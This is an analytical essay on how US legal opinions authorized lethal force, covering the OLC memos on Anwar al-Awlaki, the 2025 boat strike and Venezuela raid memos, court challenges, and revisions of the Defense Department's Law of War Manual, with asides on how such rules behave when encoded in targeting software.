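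The three reporters did not name the blog or state outright that the first memo had ignored the statute. The memo's released text is consistent with that reading, since it never mentions section 1119 and Barron's opening summary covers only the assassination order and the Constitution. But the released text cannot settle the matter, because the memo contains more deletions than text, according to the First Amendment Coalition, which obtained it through a lawsuit. The reporters also depended on officials, and Common Dreams (2013) dismissed their article as a summary of unverified official justifications. The officials are easier to believe on this point, though, because they were describing an oversight by their own side.

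If the account is right, OLC overlooked a criminal statute directly relevant to the plan, and a writer outside the government pointed it out. Officials did not know where al-Awlaki was in the spring of 2010. If they had found him then, they could have killed him relying on an opinion that apparently did not address whether the killing would be murder.

The correction also depended on leaks. The *Washington Post* had reported in January 2010 that al-Awlaki was on a military list of Americans to kill or capture, and a few months later that he was on a CIA list too. Without these reports, a blogger would have had little reason to ask about the statute. People who review secret changes cannot count on leaks, but they can separate the legal question from the secret facts. Without naming a target, Barron could have asked outside criminal lawyers whether section 1119 binds government officials.

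### Why the killing would not be murder

Barron addressed the statute in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010), dated 16 July. The Los Angeles Times (2014) reported that a federal court released a redacted version in June 2014.

Barron's argument begins with a cross-reference in section 1119, which punishes offenders "as provided under" three other sections of the criminal code, on murder, manslaughter and attempts to commit them. Those sections define murder and manslaughter as *unlawful* killing. Courts had already held that section 1119 uses their definitions, so Barron concluded that it too covers only unlawful killings. He cited a 1997 decision about a woman charged with killing her child in Japan, in which the judge wrote that Congress "did not intend to criminalize justifiable or excusable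 killings."

One traditional justification, "public authority", makes an otherwise criminal act lawful if an official performs it under valid legal authority, as when an executioner carries out a death sentence or a soldier kills an enemy in battle. Barron found no sign that Congress had meant to exclude this justification from section 1119. Senator Strom Thurmond first proposed the law in 1991, after the murder of an American teacher in South Korea. The suspect, also an American, had gone home, and federal prosecutors had no jurisdiction over the crime. Barron argued that Congress was not thinking of military operations when it closed that gap in 1994.

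This argument is stronger than the one about "severe pain" in the 2002 torture memo, which borrowed its definition from unrelated health statutes. Barron took his from sections that the murder statute itself names. A literal reading of the statute would also make an American soldier a murderer for shooting a fellow citizen who was fighting in a foreign army.

The argument has a gap, because the defendant in the 1997 case was a private person and the judge had no need to consider killings by officials. Barron acknowledged that there was little case law on how far public authority protects officials. He also accepted that Congress sometimes intends a criminal law to bind the government, and cited a 1937 Supreme Court decision that applied a wiretapping ban to federal agents.

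Public authority protects a soldier who kills an enemy within the rules of war, but not one who shoots a prisoner. Barron therefore still had to show that the United States was at war with al-Awlaki's organization, that the war extended to Yemen and that the strike would comply with the law of war.

### A war in Yemen under a 2001 authorization

In September 2001 Congress authorized the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the organizations responsible for the 11 September attacks. Al-Awlaki belonged to al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, which was formed in January 2009. Barron reasoned that officials could treat this group as part of al-Qaeda, or as an "associated" force fighting on its side. The authorization does not contain the word "associated", but judges had accepted the idea in detention cases. The authorization had thus come to cover more organizations without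 any change to its text.

To deal with al-Awlaki's citizenship, Barron relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, a 2004 case about an American captured with the Taliban in Afghanistan. The Supreme Court had found that the authorization allowed the military to detain him because detaining enemy fighters is a normal part of war. Barron reasoned that killing enemy fighters is also a normal part of war. The ACLU later objected to the same argument in a shorter Justice Department paper, saying that a decision about detention on an actual battlefield could not justify killing American suspects anywhere in the world.

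Location was a harder problem, because Yemen was, in Barron's words, "far from the most active theater of combat." He conceded that there was little precedent on whether a war against a non-state group extends to its members in another country. He also cited the law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell and the UN investigator Philip Alston for the opposing view that the intensity of the fighting in each country matters. Barron preferred to consider the facts of each case. He found that the group's organized presence in Yemen, and the attacks it was planning from there, made the strike part of the existing war.

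Barron also cited *Youngstown*, which the torture memo had omitted, for the conventional point that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action. Unlike Yoo's, his argument therefore depended on the consent of Congress.

On the law of war, Barron relied on assurances from the Department of Defense that anyone in the chain of command would have to abort the strike if civilian casualties would be disproportionate, and that the military would accept a surrender. He concluded that a "virtually identical" CIA strike would also be lawful, but much of his reasoning about the agency is still secret. A separate Justice Department paper on the CIA's role, which VICE News obtained, is also heavily redacted.

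### Capture, imminence and due process

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking a person's life "without due process of law". Barron accepted that the amendment probably protected al-Awlaki even in Yemen. He used the balancing test from *Hamdi* to decide how much process the government owed al-Awlaki. Under that test, a court weighs the individual's interest against the government's interest and the burden of further procedures.

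He concluded that the Constitution required nothing more in a case with these features:

- The target's activities posed a "continued and imminent threat" of violence or death to Americans.
- The most senior intelligence officials had reviewed the factual basis for the strike.
- Capture was infeasible, and the CIA and the military kept checking whether that had changed.

*Hamdi* only partly supports this conclusion. The Supreme Court held that a detained citizen must have a chance to dispute, before a neutral decision-maker, the claim that he is an enemy fighter. In a passage Barron had quoted in February, it added that the government need not offer this at the moment of capture, only once it decides to keep holding him. But a person killed by a missile cannot have a hearing later, so officials have to catch any mistake before the strike.

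The list of conditions is also less restrictive than it looks. Barron stressed that the facts given to him were sufficient and declined to decide whether any of them was necessary. The memo therefore neither cleared officials to kill someone in different circumstances nor banned strikes when capture was feasible. An engineer who turned such an opinion into a checklist of compulsory items would create a rule stricter than the opinion, and a later lawyer could remove an item without contradicting anything Barron wrote.

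According to emptywheel's *DOJ Places David Barron’s Anwar Awlaki Memos*, OLC has posted both memos in a category of opinions that "may not reflect the Office's current views." The public therefore cannot tell whether OLC still agrees with them.

### A broader meaning of "imminent"

The Justice Department restated the argument in an unclassified "white paper" that did not name al-Awlaki. The draft, *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), is dated 8 November, less than six weeks after the strike. According to *U.S. Department of Justice 'White Paper' addresses legal basis* (Crook, 2013), NBC News obtained a copy in February 2013, and the department soon released a nearly identical version.

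| | July 2010 memo, released text | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Al-Awlaki | Any US citizen who is a "senior operational leader" of al-Qaeda or an associated force |
| Who assesses the threat | "The highest officers in the Intelligence Community" | "An informed, high-level official" |
| Meaning of "imminent" | No definition | Continual involvement in planning attacks can be enough |
| When capture is infeasible | No general test | When it is physically impossible in the time available, or the host country refuses consent |

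In the white paper, the department argued that an "imminent" threat does not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" will take place in the immediate future. It reasoned that al-Qaeda's leaders plan attacks continually, and that the government may not know of every plot or get a second chance to strike. Under its reasoning, if a member has recently been involved in activities that posed an imminent threat, and there is no evidence that he has given them up, his part in al-Qaeda's campaign supports the conclusion that he is still an imminent threat.

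The practical argument is partly persuasive, since a government that waits for the final stage of a plot may act too late. But "imminent" ordinarily refers to time, and the department instead judged imminence largely by a person's role and record. Under that test, a lack of news about the target also counts against him.

It is unclear whether this was looser than Barron's view. The released part of his memo uses the word without defining it, though he noted that the government did not know precisely when attacks would come. The strike came 14 months after he signed the memo. *Anwar al-Awlaki Is the New Aluminum Tube*, a critical piece on emptywheel, pointed out that the New York Times article presented no evidence against al-Awlaki more recent than an October 2010 plot to bomb cargo planes. Holder wrote that classified information showed al-Awlaki was still plotting when he died.

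A field in targeting software marked "imminent threat: yes or no" would look the same under both meanings of "imminent". A reviewer who compared the old and new versions would find no change, although officials could now answer "yes" about more people. The rule that the reviewer sees therefore has to include the definition.

### The case for the memo and the problem of the facts

Defenders of the memo can point to real differences from the interrogation memos. Barron wrote about one man rather than a class of prisoners, and he disclosed arguments against his position. He and Lederman also reconsidered their work when they came to doubt it, and other administration lawyers widely approved the result. In 2008 the two had published a long attack on the theory that a president may disregard acts of Congress in wartime, and they did not rely on that theory when a statute posed an obstacle.

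Some criticism of the memo was inaccurate. On the day of its release, Benjamin Wittes, an editor of the website Lawfare, predicted that many people would mischaracterize it, then summarized it plainly in *The Al-Aulaqi OLC Memo* (Wittes 2014). Barron had argued that the government's internal review was all the process the Constitution required in this case, but the Los Angeles Times wrote that day that he had advocated killing a citizen without due process.

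The more serious objection is that the executive alone judged the facts. The ACLU compared the white paper to assuming that a defendant is guilty and then asking whether a trial would be useful, because the department assumed that the target was a senior operational leader. Barron and Lederman, unusually, researched and cited intelligence reports themselves, which Bybee had not done in 2002, but those reports came from the executive's own agencies. According to an early version of a New York Times report, archived by News Sniffer, the government removed an 11-page section of evidence before releasing the July memo. Readers can therefore check Barron's reasoning but not most of the facts he applied it to.

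Some of the evidence is public. Abdulmutallab pleaded guilty, and prosecutors filed a detailed account of what he had told the FBI about al-Awlaki. He first said that a man called Abu Tarek had sent him. About a month later, when he resumed cooperating, he identified this man as al-Awlaki. Al-Awlaki never had a defence lawyer, who would have questioned Abdulmutallab about that change.

Careful legal review did not prevent other deaths. The September strike also killed Samir Khan, an American who edited the group's magazine. Officials had considered adding Khan to the target list but decided against it because they had little evidence tying him to a plot. Two weeks later, a drone strike killed al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son, Abdulrahman. The strike was aimed at an Egyptian member of al-Qaeda who was not there.

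### Why the father's two lawsuits failed

In August 2010 al-Awlaki's father, Nasser, asked a federal court to forbid the killing unless his son posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent threat" that nothing short of lethal force could stop. He also wanted the government to disclose its criteria for killing citizens. The government refused to confirm or deny that it had authorized a strike, although it had told congressional committees in February that it had.

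Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, in December 2010. He asked how the government could need a judge's approval to put an American abroad under electronic surveillance but not to kill him. He did not answer the question because he found that the court had no power to hear the case.

One reason was that Nasser could not sue on his son's behalf. To act as his son's "next friend", he had to show that his son could not go to court himself and that he was truly dedicated to his son's interests. According to Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama (D.D.C. Dec. 7, 2010) (dismissing suit)*, Bates found that he had shown neither. The government had said that it could not lawfully kill al-Awlaki if he surrendered peacefully, and al-Awlaki had said publicly that he would never surrender.

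The other reason was the political question doctrine, under which courts leave certain decisions to Congress and the president. Bates ruled that judges were not equipped to decide whether a particular person abroad was dangerous enough to kill. He called this conclusion "somewhat unsettling" but denied that it let the president kill any American he labelled an enemy. Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010) argues that it did, provided the president kept his plans quiet. Nasser did not appeal.

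After the strikes, he and Khan's mother sued four current and former officials for damages, including the former CIA directors Leon Panetta and David Petraeus. In 2014 another judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia disagreed with Bates and held that the court could hear the case. She wrote that the government's war powers did not give it "carte blanche" to take a citizen's life without due process or any judicial review. She rejected the claims for Khan and Abdulrahman because the officials had not targeted them, and negligence does not violate the Due Process Clause. But she found the claim that officials had denied Anwar al-Awlaki due process "plausible".

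She dismissed that claim as well, because she found no legal basis for awarding damages. In *Bivens* (1971), the Supreme Court had allowed some suits against federal officers for constitutional violations, but it had since extended that ruling to only two new situations. The judge declined to add a third, citing national security and the separation of powers.

Bates had contrasted the first lawsuit with prisoners' petitions, in which judges examine what the government has already done. The second lawsuit concerned a past action, and it failed too. No court ever ruled on whether al-Awlaki posed an imminent threat or whether the government could have captured him.

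## When the opinion rests on the president's own findings: the boat strike and Venezuela memos

The al-Awlaki memo approved the killing of one named man and cited intelligence reports about him. Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats that the administration says carry drugs. They have done so under a secret memo from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose central premise reportedly comes from President Trump's own statements. In December 2025, OLC wrote a second memo, on a plan to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Justice Department has released a redacted version of the second memo, so readers can see how OLC's lawyers treated facts they could not confirm.

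The boat strikes had killed at least 249 people and hit at least 81 vessels by 1 December 2026, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026). *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (Inquisitr, 2026) cites an Associated Press count of at least 246 dead. The reported death toll on 30 September was 234, according to *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (Kalmbacher, 2026).

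### The order came before the written opinion

Judge Paul Engelmayer (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, a ruling in a lawsuit for the memo's release, gave the order of events:

- **25 July 2025:** Trump authorized the Department of Defense to use military force against "foreign criminal groups" designated as terrorist organizations.
- **5 August:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an "execute order" for lethal strikes on suspected drug vessels. It reportedly did not require the military to identify anyone aboard first.
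- **2 September:** The strikes began.
- **5 September:** OLC issued its memo on the legal authority for them.

By these dates, OLC issued its opinion a month after the order to strike and three days after the first deaths. It may have advised orally or in draft before it finished the memo. It gave oral advice before signing its memos on waterboarding in 2002, on al-Awlaki in 2010 and, later, on Venezuela. If it also did so for the boat strikes, its lawyers may have reviewed the plan in time, but nobody outside the government can check what facts they had or what conditions they attached.

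A less favourable explanation is that officials decided first and the lawyers supplied reasons afterwards. The ACLU (2026) called the memo "post-decisional" in its brief, while the Department of Justice (2026) described it as advice to help inform the president's decisions. The label affects whether the government may keep the memo secret, so each side has a stake in its own description. Even if the memo came too late to inform the first strike, it preceded most of the campaign.

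Accounts of who took part in the review also differ. Charles Young, Trump's nominee for Army general counsel, told a senator that the opinion came from an "interagency lawyers working group", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Request for OLC Memo and July 2025 Directive Concerning Lethal Strikes*. Just Security's *The Caribbean Strikes and the Collapse of Legal Oversight*, by a former Navy judge advocate and a former Defense Department lawyer, cites reports that the administration kept Pentagon and command lawyers out of any meaningful review.

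The two former officials say that in such a review, the military command responsible for the region normally writes a plan, and senior lawyers from the White House, the Pentagon, the State and Justice Departments and the intelligence agencies examine it together, with help from career specialists. The former officials admit they do not know whom the administration consulted this time. Young's account and theirs could both be accurate, because a working group can include each agency's political appointees and leave out its specialists.

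### What is known of the secret memo

Members of Congress and their staffs got access to the boat strike memo in mid-November 2025. The public has only descriptions of it, which differ in reliability.

| What the memo is said to contain | Who described it |
|---|---|
| An analysis of the legal authority for the strikes | The court |
| Reasoning that "would not constrain any use of force anywhere in the world" | A senator, after Congress gained access |
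| An armed conflict between drug cartels and the United States and its allies | Unnamed officials, through the press |
| Drugs, rather than people, as the target | Unnamed officials, through the press |
| Protection from prosecution for the personnel involved | Unnamed officials, through the press |

The senator's remark, from the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, is a critic's judgment of the memo's breadth and reveals little about its argument. Republicans who read the memo generally said they were satisfied.

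Most of the rest of the opinion depends on the claim of an armed conflict. Outside war, a state may kill a suspected criminal only in extreme necessity, for example to stop an imminent threat to life, but in an armed conflict its forces may attack enemy fighters who pose no immediate danger. *Memo Blessing Boat Strikes Relies on Trump's Claims* (Goddard, 2025) quotes a press report that the opinion "hangs on" this claimed conflict. According to Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes*, the New York Times described a memo of about 40 pages that relies on Trump's own words.

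The reference to allies suggests collective self-defence, the right of one state to help another repel an armed attack. It may have been included because it is easier to find an armed conflict in Colombia, where guerrillas have fought the state for decades, than in the sale of cocaine in American cities. OLC's later memo on Venezuela supports this reading. It begins with Colombia's war against the FARC, a guerrilla group that sold drugs to fund its revolution, and refers to an earlier explanation of American support for Colombia.

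The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings By Claiming the Target Is Drugs* (2025) reported the memo's argument that the drugs are the target. The reasoning appears to be that drug sales finance the cartels' fighting, so a cocaine shipment is a military target, as some governments consider an enemy's oil to be. Officials would then not have to decide whether each person aboard is a fighter. They would still have to weigh any expected civilian deaths against the military value of destroying the cargo, and it is not publicly known how they do so.

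OLC has also defended attacking the crews. In the Venezuela memo, its lawyers called the people on the boats "members of non-state armed groups". They added that civilians who assist in "war-sustaining activities" may lose their protection, a reading of "hostilities" that Just Security's *The OLC Maduro Memorandum* rejects. As in the 2002 torture memo, the arguments overlap, so the conclusion can stand even if one of them fails. But the arguments about the cargo and the crew both fail if there is no armed conflict.

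### How an opinion protects people from prosecution

John Rizzo, who received the 2002 letter approving the waterboard, later called such advice a "golden shield". Goldsmith explains the phrase in *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* (Executive Functions), arguing that an official who relies on an OLC opinion is very unlikely to go to prison, even if the opinion is wrong.

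One reason is a constitutional doctrine called entrapment by estoppel, under which the government violates due process if it tells someone that an act is legal and then punishes him for reasonably relying on that advice. The doctrine may not cover collusion between the lawyer and the client, but Goldsmith doubts that a court would ever test this limit.

The other reason is that each administration needs officials to trust its own legal opinions. If a new Justice Department prosecuted people who had relied on the previous one's opinions, officials would stop relying on OLC even when its advice was sound. Eric Holder condemned the CIA's interrogation programme before he became Attorney General, but in office he declined to prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance.

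Goldsmith warns that this restraint may not outlast the present administration. He also expects Trump to issue hundreds or even thousands of pardons to people who have not been charged, which would make the opinions less important as protection.

An OLC opinion thus loosens a limit even if no court ever accepts its reasoning. Officers must obey orders unless they are patently illegal, such as an order to murder a civilian. An opinion that approves the operation settles for officers whether to obey and removes a personal reason to refuse.

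This protection is hard to rely on when the opinion is secret. Engelmayer noted that the Defense Department's general counsel had sworn that only a limited number of senior leaders, or their lawyers, had seen the department's copy of the boat strike memo. Holder's promise covered only acts within the scope of the legal advice. A drone operator who has not read the memo cannot judge that scope, and neither can an engineer told to change a setting because "the lawyers have cleared it".

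### The argument over the boats

A Justice Department spokesperson called the strikes "consistent with the law of armed conflict", according to Dailyfly's *Civil Liberties Groups Demand DOJ Reveal Legal Basis for Lethal Drug-Boat Strikes*. Some retired military lawyers have offered supporting arguments. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that Charles Dunlap, formerly the Air Force's second most senior judge advocate, said in a podcast that traffickers intend harm because they want to create addicts. It also describes an argument, which the opinion reportedly mentions, that treats cocaine and fentanyl as chemical weapons.

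These arguments show why a government might regard trafficking as more than ordinary crime, but they do not establish an armed conflict, which requires organized groups engaged in sustained fighting. If knowingly selling a deadly product were enough, a president could classify many kinds of smuggling as war by describing the harm they cause.

Martin Lederman, who helped write the al-Awlaki memo, considers the boat strikes murder under both civilian and military law. According to Goldsmith, Lederman also thinks they breach the assassination ban and have no basis in the president's constitutional powers. This is consistent with Lederman's earlier work, since in 2010 he and Barron relied on an authorization from Congress and on a conflict that courts had already recognized. Trump ordered the boat strikes without congressional authorization, and Trump's critics dispute that a conflict exists.

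The two former government lawyers in Just Security argue that the strikes would lack a legal basis even if the administration's facts were true. If they are right, better intelligence about the boats would not supply one, because the error is treating trafficking as war. Because the memo is still secret, the public cannot tell how OLC answered this objection.

The administration could at least have separated its facts from its assumptions. In *Hypothetical Legal Review of Narcotrafficking Strikes*, Maurer, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, drafted the kind of review that a judge advocate should have given a commander before the first strike. He used only public facts and assumptions that he labelled as such, so a commander can see which premises still need evidence.

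### "War in the constitutional sense"

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Venezuela and seized Maduro and his wife to stand trial in the United States. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, had addressed the plan in a 23 December memo to the National Security Council's legal adviser. The Department of Justice lists the memo in its online reading room. *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio 2026) reports its release in redacted form on 13 January.

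In *Proposed War Department Operation to Support Law Enforcement Efforts in Venezuela* (2025), Gaiser describes the narrow question before him as whether the president could lawfully order the military to help remove Maduro "consistent with domestic law". He based his answer on the facts "as explained to us" the day before.

Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, described this weakness before the memo came out, in Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* He pointed out that OLC answers only the questions the White House asks, on the facts the White House chooses to present. He said the White House might ask only about arresting a fugitive and leave out Trump's stated aim of controlling Venezuelan oil. Gaiser did treat the raid as support for an arrest and drew heavily on a 1989 OLC opinion about law enforcement abroad, but he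 also considered whether the operation amounted to a war.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. OLC has long inferred that a president may use force on his own authority if the operation serves an important national interest and stays below "war in the constitutional sense". To decide whether an operation stays below that threshold, OLC considers its nature, scope and duration, including whether it involves ground troops, how many casualties are likely and whether it could escalate. Neither Congress nor the courts have endorsed this test. Bauer considers the national interest part "meaningless", because the president has the final say on it within the executive branch and the list of interests is open-ended.

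Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* compares the Venezuela plan with two operations that OLC had approved earlier.

| | Haiti, 1994 | Libya, 2011 | Venezuela, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bombing | None in preparation for the landing | Yes, but not in preparation for an invasion | Yes, in preparation for the raid |
| UN Security Council authorization | Yes | Yes | No |

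In the Haiti opinion, OLC had counted the lack of preparatory bombing in the operation's favour, and in the Libya opinion, the lack of a planned ground invasion. Gaiser used both opinions to support an operation that included bombing and ground troops. He acknowledged that troops on the ground are the kind of force most likely to need Congress's approval, but said this was not decisive.

Past opinions can be combined in this way because OLC tends to write down its approvals but not its refusals, and lists relevant factors without setting firm limits. Training a model on published OLC opinions would give it many examples of approval and few of refusal.

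Gaiser said the hardest part of his analysis was the risk that the raid would lead to a wider war. American losses might have compelled a larger response, and Maduro's removal might have caused unrest. Officials assured him that they had no contingency plan for either event, and he took this as evidence that the operation would remain limited. Under this approach, officials weaken their legal case if they prepare for a danger. OLC's 2018 opinion on strikes in Syria had instead counted the military's plans to prevent escalation in the operation's favour.

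### Who decides the facts

In earlier opinions on the use of force, OLC itself determined whether an operation fell short of war. Gaiser instead wrote that the president "likely could conclude" that it did. KEYT quotes a similar passage, in which he advised that the president "could reasonably make the determinations necessary" to order the raid.

He was candid about the evidence for those determinations. He wrote that Maduro "could be described" as the de facto leader of a trafficking network of Venezuelan officers, but disclosed that the intelligence agencies had trouble confirming that Maduro directed the trafficking. The two drug enforcement reports he cited did not list Maduro among the network's important members, and one named someone else as its leader. He called the intelligence on Maduro's ties to the claimed conflict with the cartels "somewhat contradictory".

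In 2002, Yoo and Bybee disclosed much less of the case against their position than Gaiser did. His candour lets readers compare his conclusion with the evidence. But it did little to restrain the operation, because he left the president free to resolve every doubt.

Some deference is defensible because presidents receive intelligence from many agencies and OLC's lawyers cannot run their own investigations. Every legal opinion, including Bybee's letter on Zubaydah and Barron's memo on al-Awlaki, assumes some facts. But a lawyer can limit an opinion to stated facts and require someone independent to confirm them. Limiting the opinion does little to restrain the person who wants to act if he also decides whether the facts permit the action.

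Subordinates are poorly placed to object. Executive Order 14215 binds employees to the president's view of the law but does not mention his view of the facts. A finding that the country is in an armed conflict involves both law and fact, so a civilian lawyer who doubts the intelligence may appear to contradict the president's legal position.

### The question left open

The UN Charter forbids one state to use force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Gaiser accepted that the raid would be a use of force but reached no definitive conclusion on whether it would violate the Charter. He argued that he did not need to decide, because international law does not restrict the president's domestic authority to order such a seizure. He also accepted that the law of armed conflict would govern how the troops fought. According to Pompilio's summary, Gaiser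 found the operation consistent with international law, but the passages quoted elsewhere do not support that.

Thomas Lee, a senior Pentagon lawyer in Trump's first administration, criticizes the omission in Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC's Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters* (2026). He thinks the government could have made plausible arguments from self-defence, an invitation by the Venezuelan opposition or the country's humanitarian crisis. Just Security counters that Gaiser had no self-defence argument. Gaiser wrote that military commanders had not advised him that Maduro was a direct or imminent threat to US forces. That concession seriously weakens Lee's self-defence argument, though not necessarily the other two.

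If a compliance system had a single field for legal approval and an official entered "yes" based on this memo, the system would record an answer on international law that OLC had declined to give. The field would have to specify which body of law the approval covers.

### Changing the facts under an unchanged rule

In the torture memos, government lawyers changed the meaning of a word. The president could justify the boat strikes without changing the rule that soldiers may kill enemy fighters, because finding that the country was at war with the cartels extended the rule to more people. Software also allows a rule to be extended to more people without changing the rule itself.

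In this invented example, a system tracks 200 boats and gives 20 of them a score above 0.9 for carrying drugs. It may propose a strike on one of those 20 only if the crew belongs to a group on a list of parties to an armed conflict.

| Groups on the list | Evidence of the crew's membership | Boats proposed |
|---|---|---|
| No cartels | Identification of the people aboard | 0 |
| One cartel added | Identification of the people aboard | 2 |
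| One cartel added | The boat's type and route | 12 |

The rule's wording, the 0.9 threshold and the model are the same in every row. A reviewer who compared only those would miss the rise in proposed strikes from none to 12. The first increase comes from a legal finding about who is at war with the United States, and the second from accepting weaker evidence of membership.

Weaker evidence of this kind is a realistic concern. Inquisitr reported that when Southern Command announced the strike of 30 November 2026, it described a fast boat on a known trafficking route and cited confirmed intelligence of trafficking, but did not identify the six people killed.

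One factual premise can also support several rules. Gaiser wrote that he would "adopt rather than repeat" the analysis in OLC's earlier opinions on the cartels, so any error in those opinions could carry over into his. Similarly, several rules in software may use the same list of parties, so adding one entry loosens all of them. A reviewer therefore needs to know every rule that uses the list before approving an addition.

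Missing information needs similar care. If a system stores the risk of escalation as a number and treats an empty field as zero, someone can get approval by leaving the field blank instead of entering a low estimate, much as the absence of a contingency plan helped the case for the Venezuela raid. A safer system would not proceed until someone had entered an estimate.

Adding an organization to the list of enemies determines which body of law applies, and so does lowering the evidence needed to count someone as a member. Both changes deserve the same scrutiny as a change to the rule, even when officials present them as routine intelligence updates. Requiring a legal review of every factual update would be unworkable, since a radar station can move overnight and operators have to record its new position at once. A change like that does not affect which body of law applies.

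## How published rules were corrected: revisions of the Law of War Manual

Outside critics saw most of OLC's wartime opinions late, through leaks or lawsuits. The Department of Defense, by contrast, publishes its general interpretation of the law of war in a manual that anyone can compare with the treaties. It has revised the manual three times since 2015, each time after people outside the department objected.

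### What the manual is and what force it has

In June 2015 the department released its first law of war manual for all the armed services. The general counsel, Stephen Preston, said it was for practical use by lawyers and others at headquarters and in the field, as Marshall (2015) reported in *Pentagon Releases Guidelines to Legal Warfare Principles*. Newton writes in *Framing Thoughts on the DoD Law of War Manual and this Commentary* that the project began in the late 1980s as an update of a 1956 Army manual. A small group of lawyers in the general counsel's office wrote the early draft. The manual now has more than 1,200 pages and about 7,000 footnotes, and Newton complains that its length often makes it hard for a lawyer in the field to find the point they need.

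The Law of War Working Group prepares revisions to the manual, and the general counsel's office issues them. Caroline Krass, the general counsel in 2023, described the process in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. The group consulted lawyers at the military commands and at the State and Justice Departments, and considered comments from members of Congress, academics and civil society organizations. She does not describe any of these people or groups as able to approve or block a change.

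The manual is the department's authoritative guidance for judge advocates. The Army and Marine Corps follow it when their own field manual differs on a legal standard. But it is not a statute, and Krass noted that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the US government as a whole. OLC opinions and the president's legal determinations outrank it within the executive branch.

### July 2016: journalists

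The 2015 edition allowed the military to treat journalists as "unprivileged belligerents", people who take part in a war without a lawful combatant's right to do so. Next TV's *DOD Revises War Manual to Clarify Journalist Status* pointed out that the category also covers spies, saboteurs and terrorists. Two months after the edition was published, The Intercept's *It's Not The First Time Military Reporters Have Fought The Pentagon* (2015) warned that the military could apply the label to reporters suspected of supporting the enemy. It also objected to passages on censoring journalists.

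Department lawyers met journalists and press groups over several months and, in July 2016, thirteen months after the first edition, announced a substantially revised section. *DoD Announces Update to the DoD Law of War Manual* (Department of Defense, 2016) quotes the new general counsel, Jennifer O'Connor, as saying the talks had helped the department "communicate more clearly" its support for protecting journalists. She presented the revision as better wording rather than a new practice. News organizations were well placed to obtain the revision because they could publicize their complaint, which concerned one section of a very long book.

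### December 2016: human shields and civilian workers

The next revision dealt with civilians near a military target. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a commander has to know whose deaths count. Savage reports in *To Protect Civilians, Pentagon Tightens Rules on Combat* that legal specialists argued the 2015 edition misrepresented the law in ways that endangered civilians. Martin Lederman, who had helped write the al-Awlaki memo, published one such criticism in June 2016. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note in an international law journal, cites it.

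The department tightened the manual on 13 December 2016, a year and a half after the first edition. Defence Online (2016) reported that the new wording generally treats two groups as protected civilians: civilians who work in military facilities, and human shields, whose presence one side uses to deter an attack. Planners therefore have to consider harm to both groups. The revision also added examples of precautions, such as giving warnings, estimating casualties beforehand and analysing which weapon to use. O'Connor said that the revision also reflected a recent presidential order on civilian casualties, so the scholars may not have been its only cause.

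Savage reported that critics praised some of the changes and found others muddled. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual* (Voss, 2023) gives an example that was still in the manual seven years later. The manual requires planners to consider civilian workers, but adds that such workers "assume a certain risk of injury". A footnote quotes a commentary doubting that harm to them carries as much weight as harm to other civilians.

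Officials told Lederman that readers should not assume the Defense Department agrees with the manual's footnotes. But the manual's introduction describes footnotes as support for the main text, and Voss expects an average reader to infer a sliding scale for weighing civilian casualties. An engineer might do the same and give a munitions worker half the weight of a villager in a casualty estimate.

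### July 2023: the presumption of civilian status

The longest dispute was over people who might or might not be civilians. Additional Protocol I of 1977 requires that such people be considered civilians, and it has a similar rule for houses, schools and places of worship. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but the duty could still bind it as customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. In 2015 the department's lawyers denied that customary law included this duty, arguing that a presumption of civilian status might require more certainty than is possible in war and encourage fighters to hide among civilians.

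Lederman, Oona Hathaway and Michael Schmitt objected in November 2016. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Schmitt recalls that they called the denial "clearly mistaken". They asked the department to recognize a presumption at least in these cases:

- The commander has little or no reason to think that the person is a fighter.
- Most of the evidence points to civilian status.
- The commander is not fairly confident that the target is lawful.

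Two weeks later the department issued the December revision, which kept the denial and moved it to another subsection.

In February 2022 the law professor Ryan Goodman published a catalogue of evidence for the presumption, and in March Krass promised a House committee that she would review the issue. Representative Sara Jacobs and Senator Dick Durbin sent her eight suggestions in February 2023. Another Articles of War essay traces these suggestions mainly to press reports and Just Security posts. Krass issued the revision on 31 July 2023, eight years after the first edition. The scholars had argued their case in public since 2016, and the timing suggests that the department acted because of pressure from Congress.

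| | December 2016 text | July 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | "No legal presumption of civilian status exists" | Commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless available information indicates otherwise |
| Acting in doubt | No rule stops a commander from acting on the available information | An attack may go ahead despite "some doubt", given good faith and feasible precautions |
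| Speculation | Not enough for an attack | Not enough, and being a "military-aged male" is not enough either |
| Certainty required | Good faith, with no fixed level | Good faith and professional judgment, with no fixed level |

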